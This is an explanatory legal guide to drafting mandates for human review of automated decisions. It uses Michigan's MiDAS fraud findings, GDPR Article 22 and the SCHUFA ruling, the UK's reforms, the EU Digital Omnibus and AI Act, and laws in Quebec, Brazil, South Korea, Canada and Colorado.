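# Drafting legal mandates for human review of automated decisions

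## What a human-review law does and the terms it uses

A human-review law requires an organisation that uses software to decide about people to have a person make the decision, check it, or be able to reverse it. Such decisions include whether someone gets a loan, a job, a flat or cover for an operation. An automated decision is one that software makes or that its output shapes. The output is whatever the software produces about the person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Lawyers call the organisation that uses the software the deployer and the company that built it the developer. Human review means that a person examines the automated decision or the output, before or after the decision takes effect.

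### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and for almost two years it let the program make fraud findings on its own. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that staff later reviewed 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The program alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the unemployment agency reversed 85 percent of those fraud findings, or roughly 34,000.

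Press accounts often give 93 percent instead, a figure from an early batch of cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud. A federal judge later noted that the number had come into question, and the 2017 count covers far more cases. A reversal also doesn't mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. A fraud finding carried a penalty of four times the benefits, plus interest at one percent a month.

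That same judge's dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 federal appeals decision (text on FindLaw), describes how the program worked. MiDAS took the wages an employer had reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. If a woman drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March, the program treated her as earning $100 in every week since New Year, so her January benefits looked improper. It then sent her a questionnaire, which never used the word "fraud", asking why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offering eight answers. Choosing "I needed the money" led to an automatic finding of fraud. Failing to reply within ten days did too, and federal investigators said this accounted for most of the findings. Only the answer "Other" took a case out of the automatic process.

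A reviewer could have stopped most of this with a little information that the flag did not contain: the claimant's week-by-week wages, some sign that the questionnaire had reached her, and her own account of what she had reported and why. Drafters call such material primary evidence, meaning the facts and documents of the case rather than the software's output about them.

The state's count also includes 22,589 cases that the program opened and then passed to an investigator. The agency reversed 44 percent of those, which is about half the error rate of the program alone but still very high. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. But the investigators may also have had the same limited information as the program, and their caseload probably included more people who had replied, since answering "Other" took a case off the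 automatic track. The published figures do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses the Michigan case alongside the Dutch child-benefit scandal and Australia's Robodebt.

### The parts of a review law

Michigan's legislature responded with an act that, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016), passed the House 108 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0. The core of it is one short subsection of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act*, in force since April 2017 and kept in the version that took effect on 17 July 2026. Set against the six parts that every review law has to settle, it looks like this:

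| Part | What the drafter has to settle | Michigan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Which decisions about people fall under the law | A finding, open to sanctions, that a claimant intentionally misled the agency |
| Trigger | Which words bring a particular decision under the law | "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" |
| Reviewer | Who reviews, and what they must do | An "employee or agent", who must "examine the facts and independently determine" intent |
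| Moment | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards on request | Before the agency makes the finding |
| Proof | What record shows that the review happened, and who must produce it | No rule of its own |
| Remedy | What the person gets if the review was missing or poor | No rule of its own; the usual redetermination and appeal |

The word "solely" makes the rule narrow, because it excludes a finding that rests on the computer's discrepancy plus almost anything else. Michigan partly closes this gap with a second sentence that requires an employee to examine the facts before any such finding, whatever it rests on. The word "agent" was harmless in 2016, but it could now be read to include software, so a drafter today would do better to write "natural person".

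A law can also define the decisions it covers too broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a guide for state lawmakers, criticised a New Jersey bill whose definition covered any computation that "facilitates human decision-making". That definition would include the traffic counts that determine when a highway system closes a lane.

The timing of review probably did the most harm in Michigan, because claimants there always had a right to request review but needed adequate notice to use it. If they protested within 30 days, they could ask the agency to redetermine the finding, then go to an administrative law judge, a state commission and the courts. Only about 7 percent of fraud cases from the period were resolved on appeal (4,955, against 62,784 in which nobody appealed). The *Cahoo* dissent largely explains why. The program searched back six years and mailed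 letters to whatever address was on file, and thousands came back undelivered. State auditors found that more than 90 percent of calls to the number on the letters went unanswered. Claimants who reached a hearing found no agency file to dispute.

Drafters most often leave out rules on proof. The burden of proof is the obligation to prove a point or lose on it. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from certain facts unless the other side proves otherwise. A statute could presume that no review took place unless the deployer produces a record of it. Michigan's subsection has no such provision, and the omission may matter. The claimants in *Cahoo* argued that state and federal law already required agency representatives to examine claims when MiDAS was running. The court did not need to decide whether they were right. If they were, some 40,000 findings went out despite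 a duty of review that lacked such a provision.

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants also sued, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2024). An earlier ruling had reduced the number of people who could claim (State of Michigan, 2022). About 3,000 people shared the settlement (University of Michigan, 2024), compared with the 49,910 covered by the state's review. Refunds also came late. One plaintiff discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

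### What the review is for

Legislators want human review for some mix of three reasons: to correct errors, to give the person affected a hearing, and to keep someone answerable for the result. These reasons call for different clauses, even though a preamble can state all three together.

A law meant to correct errors should reach every adverse outcome, meaning any decision that denies, ends, reduces or worsens the terms of something a person sought or had. People who never opened the letter announcing the decision are no less likely to have been wronged than people who complained. The reviewer also needs primary evidence. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), sent to the states soon after Michigan turned off its automatic findings, required agency staff to verify any computer match independently. The department's follow-up answers, *Attachment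 to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1*, explain that a match against a second database does not count and that confirmation must come from a source such as the employer or the claimant.

Accurate decisions do not always require a person, though. Under the same answers, a state may find an overpayment without staff involvement if it does not allege fraud, the claimant had proper notice and did not reply, and the employer's information is enough to determine the amount for each week. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) also bars the agency, outside the review clause, from using prorated quarterly wages to reduce benefits. That ban probably does more to prevent this particular error than any reviewer would.

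A hearing requires different provisions, namely a notice that states the accusation, time to answer, and a reviewer who receives the answer and can act on it. An expert who silently rechecked every wage record would do much for accuracy but would not give the claimant a hearing. The 2015 letter addresses this separately. When a claimant's information conflicts with another source, the state must contact the claimant, explain the conflict and allow a rebuttal. The MiDAS questionnaire invited claimants to add a statement, but the program ignored it unless they had also ticked "Other".

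Keeping someone answerable means that an identifiable official makes the decision and can explain it. The Labor Department insisted that staff make fraud findings because such findings depend on credibility and intent. MiDAS made them automatically, and the majority in *Cahoo* agreed that it made no sense to let a program make findings that require judging a person's intent. But the majority held two of the agency's supervisors immune from the suit. They were accused of shaping the agency's forms, and no earlier case had clearly established that those forms were unlawful for these four claimants, who had a chance to appeal before the state took their money.

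Naming a reviewer can expose that person to blame for a system's failures. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of American bills for the Social Science Research Council, uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a worker in this position. A caseworker who has to approve hundreds of flags a day, with no time to open the files, is formally accountable but corrects very little. A drafter who cares about accountability should therefore make the deployer liable as well as requiring the reviewer's signature.

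### Ban and duty to review

Review laws come in two basic forms. A ban forbids a deployer to let software alone make a decision, or allows it only on stated conditions. An invented example:

> A deployer must not issue an adverse outcome that software alone has decided.

A duty to review allows the automated decision and obliges the deployer to provide a reviewer:

> If a person asks for review within 30 days of receiving an adverse outcome, the deployer must ensure that an employee with power to change the outcome examines the case and replies in writing.

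Under the ban, all 40,195 of Michigan's fully automatic findings would have been unlawful from the day they went out, even if the claimant never heard of them. The 22,589 findings that an investigator handled would probably have stood, though many of them were bad. Under the duty, every finding would have stood until someone asked for review, and judging by Michigan's record on appeals, few people would have asked. A duty can also apply before the decision takes effect, which avoids that problem but requires reviewing every decision. The first sentence of Michigan's subsection is a ban, and the second is a duty.

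In either form, reviewers can approve decisions without properly examining them. Many drafters therefore require meaningful human review, which must meet a law's tests of authority, competence, information and independent judgment. UK law uses the term "meaningful human involvement".

### Where the wording comes from, and how varied it has become

The ban is the older form in Europe. France's data law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated profiling, and barred administrators and private bodies from basing one solely on such profiling. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps that right in Article 22. American federal law started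 by requiring checks instead of banning automated decisions. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 lets agencies compare databases, but an agency that gets a match must verify it independently and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting a federal benefit.

American state legislatures have since used many different wordings. Khan found bills that prohibit "solely relying" on AI, bills that make a human the "final" decisionmaker, and others that require "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". These terms differ in meaning. "Final decisionmaker" specifies who acts last but not what that person has to look at. Someone who monitors a system in general but never opens an individual case may satisfy an "oversight" requirement. "Meaningful review" sounds strictest, but without a definition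 it leaves the standard to a court. Khan also found that the bills differ on whether a person is involved by default or only on request.

Khan sorts the bills into four groups. The least demanding group requires only some human review, as in a 2025 Virginia law that requires "human involvement" in critical criminal-justice decisions. The second gives the worker the right to "reject, modify, and override" the output. The third requires the reviewer to gather independent evidence, as a 2026 California bill on employment decisions would have done. The fourth reserves certain tasks for people, as an Illinois bill would for nursing assessments.

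Khan writes about these bills largely as labour legislation, and many of them have union support. Protecting jobs and professional judgment is a fourth purpose, and a clause that serves it may not serve the other three. Letting a nurse override a triage score protects the nurse's judgment, and often the patient too, but it does not give the patient notice or a way to ask for a second look. Some of the weaker bills can even leave people less informed, because they drop the duty to disclose the use of AI, in a healthcare document for instance, once a human has reviewed the result. Khan warns that a business can then avoid disclosure with a cursory review.

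## Bans and their exceptions in European, British and other data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known ban on automated decisions. Lawmakers in Britain, Quebec, Brazil and South Korea have since copied parts of it or moved away from it. Article 22 binds the controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a decision about a loan or a job, the controller is usually the deployer.

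### Article 22, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such processing expressly includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A decision must meet both conditions, so the right does not cover a trivial decision that software makes alone or a serious one in which a person took a real part.

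An organisation could try to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by employing someone to click "approve" on whatever the screen shows. Under guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, finalised in February 2018, such token approval does not take a decision out of Article 22.

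Legal effects are changes to someone's rights or status. The Working Party's examples include a cancelled contract, a refused housing benefit and a refusal of entry at a border. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, gives two examples: an online credit application that software refuses automatically, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The Working Party thought that most targeted advertising would not have a similarly significant effect, but that repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone known to be in financial trouble might. Paragraph 1 does not require the effect to be bad, so on its wording an automatic approval counts too.

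Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Most of the argument over the contract exception concerns the word "necessary". The Working Party read it narrowly, so a controller cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might have no practical way to sift them without software. On that reading, a bank with enough loan officers to review its refusals would struggle to claim the exception.

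Where the exception is legal authorisation, each legislature sets the terms. Since 2017, Germany's general statute on administrative procedure has allowed a fully automated administrative act only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no margin of assessment. Such a rule would probably have let Michigan's agency calculate an overpayment by machine. It is less clear whether it would have stopped the fraud findings, because intent to deceive is a question of fact and German lawyers do not normally treat fact-finding as discretion. A drafter who wants people to judge intent should therefore say so explicitly. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in June 2018 that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

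Explicit consent is hard for a controller to rely on, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and the controller must be able to prove that the person consented. A job applicant who must agree to automated screening or lose the chance of the job has little real choice.

Article 22(3) requires a controller that relies on a contract or on consent to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to put their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. People have to ask for these safeguards, and in practice they will ask after the decision has gone against them. Article 22 therefore contains both basic forms of mandate, a ban outside the exceptions and a duty to review on request inside two of them. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. The authorising law must itself lay down suitable safeguards, and a legislature that omits them leaves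 the authorisation open to challenge.

Paragraph 4 allows a decision under one of the exceptions to use special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation, only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest. The controller needs safeguards in either case. Breaches of Article 22 fall in the GDPR's higher band of fines, up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

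The safeguards in paragraph 3 do not include an explanation, which appears only in recital 71. The EU Court of Justice has since found a right to one in the GDPR's right of access to one's own data. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the Court's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) as confirming a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. Without that ruling, the right to contest would be of little use, since a person who does not know why the software refused them has nothing specific to dispute.

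### A ban or a right to object

For years it was unclear whether paragraph 1 was a ban. It is worded as a right, which a person may have to claim before it takes effect. If so, a lender could use software to refuse every applicant and would owe human review only to those who objected. If paragraph 1 is a ban, a regulator can act against those refusals without waiting for a complaint, unless an exception covers them.

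There were decent arguments for reading Article 22(1) as a right to object to automated decisions and for reading it as a ban on them. Article 22 is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, immediately after the right to object to processing. The EU's directive on police data, adopted on the same day in April 2016, explicitly tells member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them, which suggests that the legislators would have worded Article 22 as a ban if they had wanted one. However, the consent exception makes little sense if paragraph 1 is only a right to object, because people who are content with an automated decision would not object to it. Recital 71 also describes the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise prohibited. The Working Party favoured a ban in its 2018 guidelines, but these do not bind courts.

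The Court of Justice settled the matter on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only sent its customers a probability and they chose what to do with it. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the commissioner in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

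The Wiesbaden court worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap. Under the rules on automated decisions, OQ could then demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It also held that Article 22(1) prohibits such decisions in principle, and that a breach can exist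 even if the person affected has not invoked it.

This second holding resolved the old dispute, but the ruling on scores probably matters more to a drafter. Under that ruling, a law that covers only "solely" automated decisions can still apply when a person takes the final step, if that person nearly always follows the output. By the same reasoning, the Michigan program's flag might itself have been the decision even in cases that went to an investigator, depending on how often investigators confirmed it. The published figures do not show how often they did.

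The Court did not define "strongly", so a lender that treats the score as one factor among several may fall outside the ruling. The party that produces the output now needs its own exception to the ban. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on credit scoring could count as legal authorisation, and warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the ban if it could not. Human intervention at SCHUFA is also a poor remedy, because an employee there can correct a score but only the lender can grant the loan.

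### Britain reverses the default

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, so the old rule still applies to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The government called it a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

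Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

Article 22B contains what remains of the ban. It applies to significant decisions based even partly on special category data, unless the person has explicitly consented to all of the processing behind the decision. The ban also does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. A smaller ban covers controllers that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes the resulting regime as more relaxed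 for decisions that do not use special category data and more onerous for those that do. In practice, it may be hard to tell which decisions use such data. A lender that feeds an applicant's bank transactions into a model may be processing payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union, and the ban could depend on whether those count as special category data.

Everything else falls under Article 22C, which requires the controller to tell people about the decisions it has taken about them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender that uses software to refuse a loan no longer has to show that automation was necessary, or that a law or the applicant's explicit consent allowed it, but it still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data. As with any review on request, a wrong refusal stands until the applicant challenges it.

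Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, which decisions count as similarly significant, and what the safeguards must include. Parliament has to approve the regulations but cannot amend them. This makes the law easy to update, but it also lets a minister change which decisions the rules cover without a new Act.

Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set parallel rules for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, with two differences that matter to drafters. The rules apply only to decisions with adverse effects, and they let the controller skip the usual safeguards, including notice, where telling the person would undermine an investigation or threaten national security. The controller must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement,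 so a person who cannot ask for review because they don't know about the decision still gets one. A legislature could do the same for civil decisions where notice is likely to fail.

How these provisions will work depends a good deal on the regulator's guidance, which was still labelled a draft in June 2026. ICO updated the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In its *ADM impact assessment*, ICO promises a revised assessment alongside the final guidance, but neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

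### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU has been considering a smaller change of its own. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists as COM(2025) 837. The package would have reworded the opening of Article 22 to allow a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such a decision.

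The new sentence was, if anything, more clearly a ban than the old one, since "only where" leaves little room to argue that someone has to object first. But it dropped the word "right" and widened the contract exception, so that a decision would count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. That would undo most of the Working Party's narrow reading. For example, a bank could automate its loan refusals even if it had loan officers free to make the decisions.

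The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, and the presiding government redrafted it repeatedly. The first redraft was the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that this text appeared to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed this, but its paper *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still urged legislators to reject the whole package.

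The amendment came back within two months. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April from the Cypriot Presidency, presents a new version that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". In the text of 21 May, Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), paragraph 1 is again a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but it now also contains the exceptions. The safeguards and the limits on special category data follow, much as they stand today. The redraft is close enough to the original that the Court's reading of Article 22 as a ban ought to still apply.

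Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's May text still keeps the Commission's point about contracts, that a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a person could also take it. A controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This test is much weaker than the Working Party's because it compares automated methods only with each other, not with a human decision. The risk for drafters elsewhere is that a single sentence about the word "necessary" can determine how many everyday decisions escape a ban, even if the ban's structure stays intact.

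The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, records no further change to Article 22 or the recital. It also acknowledges that the lack of an impact assessment had made the whole proposal harder to examine. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, lists the last adjustments to the GDPR part, none of which is to Article 22.

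Ireland took over the presidency on 1 July and reopened some questions. It restored a clause on training AI that Cyprus had demoted to a recital, and a further text followed on 2 October (European Law Blog, *A Tempting Shortcut*). The governments agreed their position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions Article 22 in its summary of the deal, so the mandate most likely keeps the spring wording. The document itself, number 14756/26, would show whether it does, and White links to it in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

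Talks with the European Parliament could not begin until Parliament had adopted its own position. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely for this one. Until the two sides agree, the law is the 2016 text of Article 22, as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Two newer EU laws also require a human role, and both drop the word "solely". The AI Act of 2024 is mainly a product-safety law. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse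 an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this gives a person rejected by the software the right to have someone review their case. An overseer might satisfy Article 14 by monitoring the system's overall performance. The Act requires a human check of each output only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

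Article 86 of the EU AI Act, like Article 22 of the GDPR, concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If a deployer bases such a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the person affected considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person may ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that a person made with the system's help, which Article 22 usually does not, but it provides only an explanation. It also applies only where EU law does not already give that right. A rejected loan applicant may thus get an explanation under Article 86 if a loan officer was involved, but human intervention under the GDPR only if one was not.

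These duties do not yet apply. The Society for Computers & Law notes that the AI part of the Omnibus package became law separately, on 29 June 2026. That amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26, so the postponement may not apply to it directly. But Article 86 depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so it probably covers few systems before December 2027.

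The 2024 Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Neither a contract nor the worker's consent can lift this ban. The people who oversee the platform's systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, a protection that few other laws give reviewers.

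Article 11 adds a duty to review decisions that an automated system took or supported. The worker can ask for an explanation, and for the most serious decisions the platform must give written reasons by the day they take effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

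The directive's only safeguards against token approval are its requirements that reviewers be competent and have the power to override decisions, and these are harder to enforce than to write. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law, so a courier's rights depend on what each country has enacted.

### Quebec, Brazil, South Korea and Canada

Since September 2023, section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act has regulated decisions based exclusively on automated processing. A business that makes such a decision must inform the person of this no later than when it communicates the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters behind the decision. It must also give the person a chance to submit observations to an employee who is "in a position to review the decision". The section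 neither bans such decisions nor lists exceptions, and the act sets no threshold of significance, so even a minor decision triggers the notice. The section's weak point is that it does not expressly require the employee to review the decision or to reply. A company that breaks the rule can face an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, as passed in August 2018, let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions that rested solely on automated processing and affected their interests. In December 2018, before the law took effect, a presidential decree with the force of law kept the right to review but removed the words "by a natural person". In 2019, Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement that the data protection authority could adjust to the size of the business. President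 Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, and the veto stood. He argued that human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit.

The remaining right to review in Brazil's law does not specify who must carry out the review. A company can argue that it complies by running the application through the same software again, or through a second program. This may fix a data-entry error, but it does not help someone whose complaint is that the software ignores a relevant fact. Brazil's law does have a useful provision that several stricter laws lack. If a company withholds its criteria as trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

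South Korea adopted something close to the reading of Article 22 that the Court of Justice rejected. Under Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, a person may refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then either stop applying the decision or have a person process the case again, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. A person cannot refuse if the organisation relied on their consent, a legal provision or a contract, but they can still ask for an explanation. The right is therefore narrow, because consent and contract cover much of what companies do with customers. The article does not apply to automatic decisions that public authorities make under the country's general administrative law, which, like Germany's, forbids full automation where the authority has discretion.

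Unlike these laws, Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, to its own departments. It has applied since 2019, and departments had until April 2020 to comply. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of a human decision-maker, so adding an official at the end of the process does not exempt a department. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels, according to its likely effect on people's rights, health, economic interests and the environment. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but the two upper levels require human intervention at specific points and a final decision by a person.

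The grading puts reviewers where mistakes do the most harm, which a uniform ban or duty cannot do. It also lets the department assess its own project but requires it to publish the result. Because the directive is an internal policy, it gives the person affected no new right to sue, leaving them with an explanation and whatever appeal already existed.

The table compares these rules. "On request" means that the person affected has to ask. The AI Act entry describes duties that do not yet apply.

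| Law | Default rule | Trigger | Timing of review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban, with exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effect; can include a score that others draw strongly on | On request, after the decision, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise as the authorising law provides | Human intervention, a chance to comment and to contest; regulator or court |
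| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed with safeguards; ban mainly for special category data | No meaningful human involvement, with legal or similarly significant effect | On request, after the decision | Information, representations, human intervention, a way to contest |
| UK law enforcement, sections 50A to 50D | Allowed with safeguards; ban for sensitive data unless the person consents or a law allows it | As above, but adverse effects only | On request; without a request if the usual safeguards are withheld | As above, or a reconsideration with human involvement |
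| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Allowed if people can oversee the system | High-risk use; the output need not be the only basis | During use of the system | Explanation only |
| Platform Work Directive | Ban for account restriction, suspension and termination; other decisions allowed | Taken or supported by an automated system | Before the decision for accounts; otherwise on request, with a reply in two weeks | Written reasons, correction or compensation |
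| Quebec, section 12.1 | Allowed with notice | Exclusively automated, whatever the effect | On request, after the decision | Reasons, correction of data, observations to someone able to review |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Allowed | Solely automated and affecting the person's interests | On request, after the decision | Review, which need not be by a person; information on criteria |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Allowed until the person refuses | Fully automated, with significant effect on rights or duties | On request, after the decision | Decision not applied, or human reprocessing; explanation |
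| Canada, federal directive | Allowed at the two lower impact levels; human final decision at the two upper ones | Assists or replaces an official's judgment | Before the decision, at the upper levels | Explanation and existing appeals |

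## Review duties and partial bans in American state law

American states have mostly required human review of automated decisions rather than banning them. No federal statute gives people a general right to human review of automated decisions about them, so the rules come from state legislatures and regulators, often one sector at a time. Businesses must comply with three of the most important starting in 2027: Colorado's act and California's privacy regulations from 1 January, and California's act on dismissals from 1 July. The laws on health insurers, which come closest to a European-style ban, are already in force.

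### Colorado's right to review on request

Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it took effect. The original, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" and to assess their systems' impact, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). It also gave people the right to appeal an adverse decision to a human if that was technically feasible.

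The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. Twelve days before the 2026 session ended, the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and that the governor signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the earlier act had been "pretty aggressive". The new act drops the duties to manage risk and assess impact (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) and relies instead on telling people about the software and letting them challenge the result.

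The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services. Suppose a letting company's screening tool gives a prospective tenant a low score and the company turns her down. The company must have told her before using the tool that it would do so, although a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and tell her about her rights and how to get more information. If she asks, it must tell her how to correct wrong personal data and give her "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

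The act would still cover the refusal if a manager signed it. For the act to apply, the output must "materially influence" the decision, which means that it was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring the applicant. The attorney general may add presumptions on this point by rule.

The right has several weaknesses for the tenant. She can correct a wrong eviction record but not the score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. The review section sets no deadline for the company to answer and doesn't require it to hold the flat while she waits. The explanation may arrive a month after the refusal, by which time someone else has probably moved in. Review after a refusal works better for a loan or an insurance policy, which the company can still grant later. She also can't keep the software out of the decision, because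 the act contains no right to opt out (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

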